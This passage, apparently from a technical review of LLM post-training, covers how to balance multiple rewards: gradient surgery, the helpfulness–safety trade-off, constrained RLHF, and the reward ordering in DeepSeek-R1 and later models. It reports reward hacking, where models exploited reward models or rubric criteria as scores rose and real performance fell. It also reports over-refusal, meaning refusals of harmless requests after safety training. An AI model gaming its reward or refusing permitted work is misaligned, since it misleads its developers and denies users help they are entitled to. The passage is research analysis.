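Average accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. Among the four varied tasks, accuracy fell most on Countdown in every model, by 2 to 7.5 points.

Within a single task, larger gradients did tend to go with larger gains. Wu and colleagues explain the difference using the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which also appears in Lu and Jiang's analysis, together with an upper limit on curvature. For a loss f with lowest possible value f*, these give:

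2μ ≤ ‖∇f‖² / (f − f*) ≤ 2β

The constants μ and β describe the shape of the loss for one task. As the model approaches the best value on that task, the squared gradient has to shrink roughly in proportion to the remaining gap. Another task has different constants, so its gradients are on a different scale. For the simple loss f = ½cx², the squared gradient is exactly 2c times the gap. If two tasks have the same remaining gap of 0.1, but one has c = 1 and the other has c = 33, their squared gradients are 0.2 and 6.6, so the second task looks 33 times as important.

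The study shows that gradient size is a poor guide to which tasks training should focus on. The researchers did not test whether making the gradients equal would improve the model. They also could not find the cause of the imbalance, since reward, response length and the size of the advantages did not explain the differences between tasks.

### An older objection to gradient surgery

In 2022 two groups argued that methods such as PCGrad offered little benefit over ordinary training. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained translation models at Google on pairs of languages. They varied the share of English-to-French examples from 10% to 90% and plotted a curve of the best results for both languages. The results from PCGrad and four other methods were on that curve or worse, so a developer could have matched them by choosing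 the right mixture of examples.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with a plain sum of the losses. With standard techniques against overfitting, the sum matched the specialized methods on three image benchmarks and, in reinforcement learning, on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. Yu and colleagues had reported large gains for PCGrad on such tasks, but Kurin and colleagues attribute the weak baseline in that comparison to a lack of reward normalization.

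They also prove that PCGrad amounts to changing the weights in a weighted sum at each step. The first worked example shows this:

(0.2, 1.4) = 3 · (1, 0) + 1.4 · (−2, 1)

PCGrad produced the same update as plain addition with weights of 3 and 1.4. Modular surgery, however, can give mathematics a weight of 3 in one module and 1 in another, which no single pair of weights can reproduce.

The 2026 comparisons only partly answer the objection. Cai and colleagues tried three data proportions for Qwen. None of the mixed models matched the chat-only model at chat, while modular surgery exceeded that model's two-pass score of 47.9. But Cai and colleagues used the same learning rate for every run and reported no variation between repeated runs. Xin and colleagues had found that choosing from only three learning rates can change results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed, so a new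 method can appear better just because the baseline was run with less suitable settings.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that their plain baseline was weak. When they added instruction-following data to the plain mixture as a third domain, Qwen's chat score rose from 38.0 to 49.3 and its mathematics score from 58.9 to 59.3. Those scores are close to the 50.6 and 60.0 achieved with modular surgery on two domains, although the three-domain run also trained for longer. A fair test would tune the learning rate and data proportions for plain mixing, repeat each run several times and compare the best results with modular surgery.

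Lin and colleagues, a separate group, tested modular surgery on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was the strongest of the existing methods they tested, but their own method scored 5.7% higher, at 0.482 against about 0.456. Their method gives one domain extra weight in each update. Within that domain, it also discourages raising the probability of tokens that the previous update had made less likely.

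The method is designed this way because gradient conflict at a single point predicted damage poorly. In 9 of 16 controlled trials, the gradients of two domains agreed before an update, yet some of these updates still did substantial harm. Damage had a stronger correlation with how far one update reversed the previous one (0.40) than with gradient alignment across the whole model (−0.19) or a module-level measure (−0.22). The evidence for this alternative is also limited. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.69, and the method identified the tokens that would rebound only slightly better than chance. Removing the extra weight on one domain, or assigning the token penalties at random, cut the overall score by about half, to far below the score for modular surgery, so the method may be fragile.

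## Helpfulness and safety rewarded together

A detailed reply to a dangerous request is useful to the person asking but harmful to others. Because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) collected human preferences for each separately. The company's *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that, for the harmlessness data, crowdworkers wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. Models rewarded only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models rewarded for both goals, which were still very helpful.

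*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes two symptoms of a poor balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Too much emphasis on helpfulness leads to harmful compliance, especially with dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, while too much emphasis on harmlessness leads to over-refusal, where the model refuses requests it could safely answer. Developers have to measure both, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful compliance alone.

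### Conflict inside the reward model

The balance between helpfulness and safety can shift before reinforcement learning starts, when developers turn human or AI preferences into labels. One version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, labels one response in each pair as the overall winner. *Helpful or Safe?* reports that when 500 of these pairs were rescored, two general reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of them, while a scorer trained for safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore tend to favor helpfulness over safety, even if its developers never chose that trade-off.

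Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for interference inside reward models. They trained some reward models on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data, some on the harmlessness part and some on both. They started from six small language models and used three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models in total. A reward model passes a test item if it scores the correct response highest.

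| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe requests that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Dangerous requests (RewardBench) | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Requests to decline (Do Not Answer) | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |

The model trained on both goals scored below the better specialist on every test in the table. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute such gaps to interference, but comparing the mixed model with the better specialist is misleading on XSTest. The harmlessness model prefers a refusal for almost every request, so it averages 52% over the two XSTest groups. The helpfulness model nearly always prefers an answer and averages 51%. The mixed model averages 75% and is the only one that distinguishes the two kinds of request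 reasonably well. The dangerous requests are better evidence of interference, because the mixed model usually preferred the harmful answer to them even though it had trained on harmlessness data too.

The researchers then looked for the neurons behind these preferences by selecting, for each goal, the 10% with the highest average activation on that goal's data. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmlessness-only model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Setting the helpfulness neurons to zero in the helpfulness-only model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5.

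Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons promotes its own goal and often suppresses the other. A simpler explanation is that removing neurons makes the reward model's choices more random. After the removal, the harmlessness-only model's score fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest's unsafe requests and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on its safe ones, so both scores moved toward 50%.

Half of all the neurons in the two sets belonged to both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed model had by far the largest effect.

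| Neurons set to zero in the mixed model | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Shared by both goals | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Linked to harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Linked to helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

This shows that the shared neurons matter, but both goals might simply depend on them. To test for conflict, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if the directions were opposite. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. It was only −0.04 on helpfulness tests, so the evidence of conflict comes mainly from the harmlessness tests.

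Interference can therefore exist inside a reward model before anyone trains a policy with it. Reweighting cannot undo it, because the reward model has already merged the two goals into one number. The mixed model's scores were also closer to zero than the specialists'. If a developer added them to another reward under GRPO, their smaller spread would give them less influence. Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any policies, so the effect on a finished assistant is unknown.

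### A limit on harm in place of a fixed weight

Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the two goals in separate models. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness independently. The rankings trained a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harmfulness. The method then maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit d:

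maximize the average of r, subject to: average of c ≤ d

As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the usual approach is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier λ, and maximize:

average of [r − λ · (c − d)]

The multiplier plays the role of a weight on safety, but training keeps changing it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also process images, gives the update as:

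ln(new λ) = ln λ + α · λ · J

Here J is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, estimated with a moving average, and α is a learning rate. λ rises when average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The method also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ, so a large λ shifts the balance toward safety without making the updates larger.

In this invented example, λ starts at 1 and α is 0.1. A detailed answer to a harmful request scores 3 for helpfulness and has a cost of 2, while a refusal scores 0 and has a cost of −1. Helpfulness minus λ times cost is 3 − 2λ for the answer and λ for the refusal, so the refusal leads by 3λ − 3.

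| Update | Average cost relative to the limit | New λ | Share of weight on safety | Lead of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 above | 1.22 | 55% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 above | 1.38 | 58% | 1.14 |
| 3 | 3 below | 0.91 | 48% | −0.26 |

The first two updates make refusal the better choice. After the third, the harmful answer scores higher again. The limit applies to the average over all responses, so a few dangerous answers can stay within it if many others are very safe.

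Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, used Safe RLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a limit of zero on average cost. Average cost was −1.78 before training and −1.83 afterward, while the share of harmless responses went from 69% to 68%. The model met the limit both times, even though nearly a third of its responses were harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that λ fell quickly because the starting model already met the limit. A stricter limit would have kept λ high for longer, so the result depends on the threshold as well as the method.

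Among other successors, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets its safety limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD constrains the distribution of costs, which deals more directly with cases where a good average hides a few dangerous answers.

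### Updates that improve both goals

Li and colleagues' own method, GAPO, works on the gradients of the two goals. It builds on MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm that Lu and Jiang also tested, which follows the shortest weighted sum of the gradients:

minimize ‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖², with α₁, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ = 1

Unlike PCGrad, MGDA chooses new weights even when the gradients do not conflict, and it gives most of the weight to the shorter gradient. If the helpfulness gradient is (3, 0) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), the shortest weighted sum uses weights of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. The resulting direction, (0.3, 0.9), improves both goals equally. This can be a problem when the safety gradient is short because safety is nearly as good as it can get, since the weighting then gives up much of the possible gain in helpfulness.

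GAPO divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest sum. A larger p gives more of the improvement to the goal with the longer gradient.

| Method | Update | Improvement in helpfulness | Improvement in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

This helps if a larger gradient means that a goal has more room to improve, but in Wu and colleagues' runs, the tasks with the largest gradients often had little left to gain.

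Li and colleagues tested GAPO with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. To save memory, they computed the weights from only the last layer's gradients. All the models in the table were trained on the same data with the same reward and cost models, which also scored the results. The harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
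|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO improved on the starting model in both helpfulness and harmlessness, but scored about 2 points lower on helpfulness than the model trained only on helpfulness. On a second test set, made from Anthropic's data, GAPO with p = 1 scored 12.56 on helpfulness and the helpfulness-only model scored 9.44, so whether GAPO was less helpful depended on the prompts. GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, also rated GAPO with p = 1 well on both goals.

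GAPO's gain over a weighted sum of rewards was less consistent. Li and colleagues tested a version of GAPO that lets developers choose the weights. In most cases it did better when the goals had similar weights, while the weighted sum did slightly better when one goal had 80% of the weight.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that trains a model directly on pairs of responses labeled separately for each goal, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Each goal has its own DPO loss and therefore its own gradient.

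To combine them, Chen and colleagues adapted conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, g₀, and looks nearby for the update that most improves whichever goal gains least:

update = g₀ + c · ‖g₀‖ · G/‖G‖, where G = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂

The constant c sets how far the update may move from the weighted sum, and the method calculates the mixing coefficients p₁ and p₂. This correction can override the developer's priorities by putting most of its weight on the less important goal, so Chen and colleagues cap each coefficient at the weight the developer gave that goal.

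Suppose helpfulness has a gradient of (1, 0) and a weight of 0.8, and safety has a gradient of (−0.5, 1) and a weight of 0.2. With its parameter c set to 0.8, CAGrad gives safety a coefficient of 0.89, and the cap lowers it to 0.2.

| Method | Update | Improvement in helpfulness | Improvement in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| CAGrad | (0.50, 0.75) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
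| CAGrad with the cap | (0.74, 0.78) | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Both corrected updates avoid harming safety, but only the capped one keeps helpfulness ahead of safety. Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the capped method approaches points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Plain weighting can stop at the same points, so any advantage of the capped method must come from reaching a better point or reaching it faster.

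The researchers trained four models of about 4 billion parameters on helpfulness and harmlessness labels. GPT-5.1 then compared their answers with those from other methods on both goals, giving priority to harmlessness.

| Model | Wins over weighted DPO, helpfulness weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 63.9% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 57.8% | 64.5% | 53.6% |
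| Gemma3-4B, instruction-tuned | 47.6% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma3-4B, base | 57.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |

The capped method won more often than it lost in 10 of 12 comparisons. The win rates all correspond to whole or half wins out of 83, so the test appears to have used 83 prompts. With so few prompts, a win rate has to exceed about 61% to be clearly better than an even split, and only three do. When harmlessness had a high weight and each goal was scored separately, the method was often slightly less harmless than its rivals but much more helpful.

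### Joint runs that measured both failures

OpenAI changed how it combines the two scores for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward that multiplies helpfulness h by safety s, each between 0 and 1:

r = h · s

If the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s), a clearly unsafe answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe partial answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. An equally weighted sum would give them 0.45, 0.55 and 0.8 respectively, putting the unsafe answer only slightly behind the refusal. Multiplication works like a gradual version of the conditioned rewards described earlier. The helpfulness score also credits refusals that give reasons and offer safe alternatives, so these get a higher reward than bare refusals.

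To test this, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned either to comply or to refuse, and the other learned what the company calls safe completion. Human reviewers compared the two models' answers to prompts about illicit behavior, drawn from a sample of 2,000.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% |
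| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |

Safe completion also reduced clearly unsafe responses by a third. In a larger test with automatic grading, it was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on others, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. Helpfulness therefore improved with little or no loss of safety. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the multiplied reward, because the two models were also fine-tuned on different safety examples.

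The trade-off was still visible in a run from November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes using reinforcement learning to train a model for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then transferring its behavior to the final model, Beam. Safety tasks made up 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture. The run raised the rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The transfer partly reversed both changes, and Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before it, the rates moved roughly as follows.

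| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| After joint reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Final model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

The mix of prompts may explain part of the shift. Reflection used five harmful safety tasks for each harmless one, so a model that always refused would have passed about 83% of them. Refusals learned on harmful prompts could then carry over to harmless ones that look similar. Model capacity also mattered. In earlier versions, enlarging this model from 100 to 501 billion parameters with the same data cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

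The same training produced another unwanted transfer. Some tool-use tasks required the model to ask users for missing information, and it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection reduced the habit by adding two penalties to the helpfulness reward, one for needless questions and one for asking for clarification instead of answering.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) observed transfer between harmful and harmless prompts during a single GRPO run. They wanted a small reasoning model to consider how a request might be harmful before giving a safe answer, hoping this would help it judge ambiguous requests better. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a cap, and safety in the final answer. Harmless prompts had only a helpfulness reward.

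The first version added the two rewards for harmful prompts and applied the total to every token. The reasoning became far more harmful than necessary, even on harmless prompts, where nothing rewarded this. Helpfulness on harmless prompts fell long after the safety of final answers to harmful prompts had leveled off. A version that rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately was stable. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among the open models tested of its class and size.

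Safety data can also improve capability. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes computer-use agents trained on example action sequences without rewards. With the same number of training steps, adding examples of handling risks raised task success from 49.0% to 53.2% and the share of attacks avoided from 6.7% to 13.0%. Adding 81 examples of explicit refusal to that mixture raised attack avoidance to 66.3%. However, supervised training like this may behave differently from training on several rewards.

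### Training one goal after the other

When safety training follows other training, any loss of capability comes from the later stage, where no competing reward is present to prevent it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of DPO that cut harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points and successful attacks by 16.5 points. Its scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than standard DPO's across three models. Over-refusal was at most 1.1%, so a test of refusals alone would not have detected the loss of knowledge.

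The reverse order can also work. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report that safety held steady or improved in models trained only for correctness in mathematics or code. They tested two algorithms and models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their explanation applies the idea behind Lu and Jiang's covariance rule to a whole run. It predicts no change in safety if success and safety are independent, or on a harmful prompt where every response gets a correctness reward of zero. Like the covariance rule, it leaves out transfer across prompts, the most likely way for mathematics training to affect safety, so the evidence that training preserved safety comes from the experiments. The five test sets contained only unsafe or controversial requests, 1,418 in all, so the results cannot rule out an increase in needless refusals.

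## The order and timing of rewards in DeepSeek-R1 and later models

Large post-training runs usually have several stages, so developers choose when to use each reward and for how long. *DeepSeek-R1*, published online in January 2025 and in *Nature* later that year, describes these choices in unusual detail. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) calls the pipelines for R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 the most complete that are publicly documented.

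### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The total reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to following the required format, which separated the model's reasoning from its answer. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek designed R1's pipeline to fix these problems.

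| Stage | Training | Data or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning of the pretrained model | Thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | Rule-based rewards and a reward for keeping to one language |
| 3 | Fine-tuning of the pretrained model, from scratch | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others |
| 4, first 1,300 steps | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | The same kinds of reward as in stage 2 |
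| 4, last 400 steps | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general prompts | The same rewards, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety |

Stage 3 started again from the pretrained model, so the first round of reinforcement learning influenced R1 only through examples generated by the model trained in that round. To pass on reasoning ability without unwanted habits, DeepSeek kept correct solutions and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. Reused outputs may also have passed on the habit of mentioning goblins from one OpenAI model to the next.

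| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Programming (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
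| Chat (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning training in stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points and had little effect on chat performance. The final stage greatly improved chat performance without lowering the reasoning scores in the table. However, DeepSeek added the preference rewards only for the last 400 steps of that stage, so reasoning gains in the first 1,300 steps could have offset later losses. Scores from step 1,300 would show whether the preference rewards did any harm.

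### The cost of keeping to one language

The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards. The January 2025 text, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reported that this caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance". The expanded version describes the experiment behind that remark, in which DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward.

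Without the language-consistency reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. This decline in coding was measured in only one small model. It does not explain why R1 scored 9 points below R1-Zero on CNMO, because those two models also differed in fine-tuning and training length.

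Like other secondary rewards, the language reward gains influence once the model reliably solves a problem. Suppose four responses all have the right format, and one is correct but has 10% of its words in the wrong language. The advantages below use the GRPO formula from the first section.

| Other three responses | Advantage of the mixed-language answer | Advantage of correct answers in one language |
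|---|---|---|
| One correct, two wrong | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| All correct | −1.50 | 0.50 |

While some answers are wrong, the mixed-language answer still gets strong reinforcement. Once every answer is correct, GRPO pushes hard against it.

### Why preference rewards came last

DeepSeek used the more reliable rewards first. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution is hard to exploit, so training can use it for thousands of steps. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. It also tried process reward models, which grade individual reasoning steps, but dropped them partly for these reasons.

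DeepSeek had no reliable rule for scoring answers to general prompts, so it used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. It found that longer training on these preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This supports stopping early, but one run is not enough evidence that 400 steps is the best limit.

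DeepSeek also tried to protect reasoning by having the helpfulness reward model score only the final summary. But GRPO applies the same advantage to the entire response, so a high helpfulness score for the summary also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. The safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of spread when they trained on a preference reward model alone. Patterns that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses and even to the reasoning, which it did not score. In clinical counseling and creative writing, the reward kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

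The Dynalize method changes the reward during the run instead of limiting its use. A language model periodically examines the responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. An AI judge then applies them to every response. This allowed longer training and gave better results on outside benchmarks. If Dynalize also works at the scale of R1, developers could use preference rewards earlier or for longer.

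### What later models did

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed a recipe like R1's. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages. In the first two, the Qwen team fine-tuned the models on long reasoning examples, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The reinforcement learning raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps.

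The third stage taught the model to answer with or without written reasoning. To preserve the model's reasoning ability, the Qwen team included solutions it had produced after the second stage in the training data. The fourth stage used rewards for more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following. Scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell during the last two stages, which the team accepted in exchange for a more versatile model.

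R1's AIME score rose over the corresponding stages, possibly because its final stage began with 1,300 more steps of reasoning training. The two companies also used different models and data, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

For V3.2, in 2025, DeepSeek later merged the separate reasoning, agent and alignment training into one reinforcement learning stage. This was meant to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. In a single stage, the model keeps training on every skill, but it also trains on the preference rewards throughout. A developer who merges the stages therefore needs preference rewards that remain reliable over longer training than R1's 400 steps.

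In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group found that training on strict constraints and open-ended creativity together often reduced overall performance, which they called a "seesaw effect". They therefore switched to training in stages, first on instruction following, with programmed checks and fixed rubrics, and then on creative and social tasks, with rubrics written for individual prompts. The table compares their model with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model they started from.

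| Test | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench3) | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| Instruction following (Collie) | 35.77 | 40.27 |
| Instruction following (IFScale) | 54.68 | 60.79 |

Creativity and two of the three instruction-following scores improved together, so the two goals are largely compatible. These scores do not show how much the staging contributed, because that would take a joint run on the same data. Huang and colleagues present the schedule as a practical measure, not a definitive solution.

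Training in stages also let the researchers correct the rewards. In early runs, the model learned to exploit certain criteria in the rubrics. The researchers examined responses with unusually high scores, wrote a new rubric to prevent the exploits they found, and used it in all later stages. Training then became more stable and could continue for longer.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model for agents, describes nearly the reverse of R1's order. Its developers trained with a general reward model first, to correct faults such as repetitive reasoning before the reasoning and agent training began. The second part of this preference training mostly used answers without written reasoning, but it still markedly reduced circular and redundant reasoning when the model did reason. Scores for mathematics, coding and agent tasks also rose.

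This is a helpful case of transfer across prompts, and it shows that preference training need not damage reasoning when the preference training comes first. But the evidence compares successive checkpoints of one pipeline, so, like R1's table, it shows what a stage added without testing whether that stage would have worked better in another position. Testing another order for R1 would not have been very expensive. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1's own training, excluding R1-Zero and the creation of fine-tuning data, at 41,000 GPU hours, or $82,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

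### Weights that adapt during training

Instead of switching rewards on and off between stages, a developer can change their weights at every step. Lu and colleagues proposed a rule that uses the gradients of the separate objectives. For objective i, with gradient gᵢ, it measures how much a step along that gradient would improve all the objectives together:

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

It then updates the weight:

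new wᵢ = wᵢ · exp(η · Iᵢ / μ) / Z

Here η is the learning rate, μ is a constant that slows the changes, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. Lu and colleagues prove that the weights cannot collapse to zero if the learning rate shrinks quickly enough. They calculate the gradients only for the network's middle layers to save computation.

Suppose accuracy has a gradient of (2, 0), clarity (1, 0) and brevity (0, 1). The sum is (3, 1), so their influences are 6, 3 and 1. If η/μ is 0.1 and the weights start equal, they become 0.43 for accuracy, 0.32 for clarity and 0.26 for brevity. Accuracy gains weight because its gradient is long and points in the same direction as the gradient for clarity.

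The rule favors objectives with large gradients, whereas MGDA, described in the previous section, favors those with small ones. Lu and colleagues assume that a large gradient indicates the model still has much to learn, but this often did not hold across tasks in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Lu and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-8B with the mathematics rewards that Lu and Jiang later reused. The weight on brevity quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight moved to accuracy. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the best checkpoints of a run. RLOO and REINFORCE are both reinforcement learning algorithms.

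| Algorithm | Equal fixed weights | Adaptive weights | Equal fixed weights, constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 |
| REINFORCE | 0.760 / 1,336 / 0.850 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 |

The first two columns come from the main comparison, where adaptive weights gave shorter and clearer responses than fixed weights under all three algorithms. Runs with adaptive weights also reached their best checkpoints about six steps sooner on average than runs with fixed weights, which took about 70 steps.

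The last column comes from another experiment in the same paper, with a constant learning rate. There, equal fixed weights did nearly as well as adaptive ones with GRPO and RLOO, and gave much shorter and clearer responses with REINFORCE. With GRPO, a different set of fixed weights reached 0.837 / 650 / 0.970, almost the same as the adaptive result. Much of the apparent benefit of adaptive weights may therefore come from testing fixed weights under unfavorable settings, a problem Xin and colleagues pointed out in earlier work on gradient surgery.

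That other experiment also shows roughly how much results vary by chance. It tested a method that multiplies all rewards by a common factor, which is larger after the model finds a new best trade-off. Standard GRPO cancels any factor that is the same for every response in a group, so the method should have had no effect when used with standard GRPO. Yet average lengths differed by up to 82 tokens and accuracy by up to 1.8 points between those runs with and without the method. The 37-token difference between adaptive weights and the better fixed-weight run is well within that range.

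How well the method works also depends on the model. In Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shortening responses consistently reduced accuracy, and adaptive weighting helped little. Covariance-based weights, discussed earlier, had similarly mixed results.

Weights can also vary between tasks. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents, compared weights that an AI judge chose for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. On three models, the fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness changed by at most 1 point either way. The researchers chose the simpler fixed weights.

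*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that divides training into stages and keeps the rubric and its weights fixed within each one. After each stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails more often, and it clarifies ambiguous wording without changing what the criteria mean.

### An order based on measured forgetting

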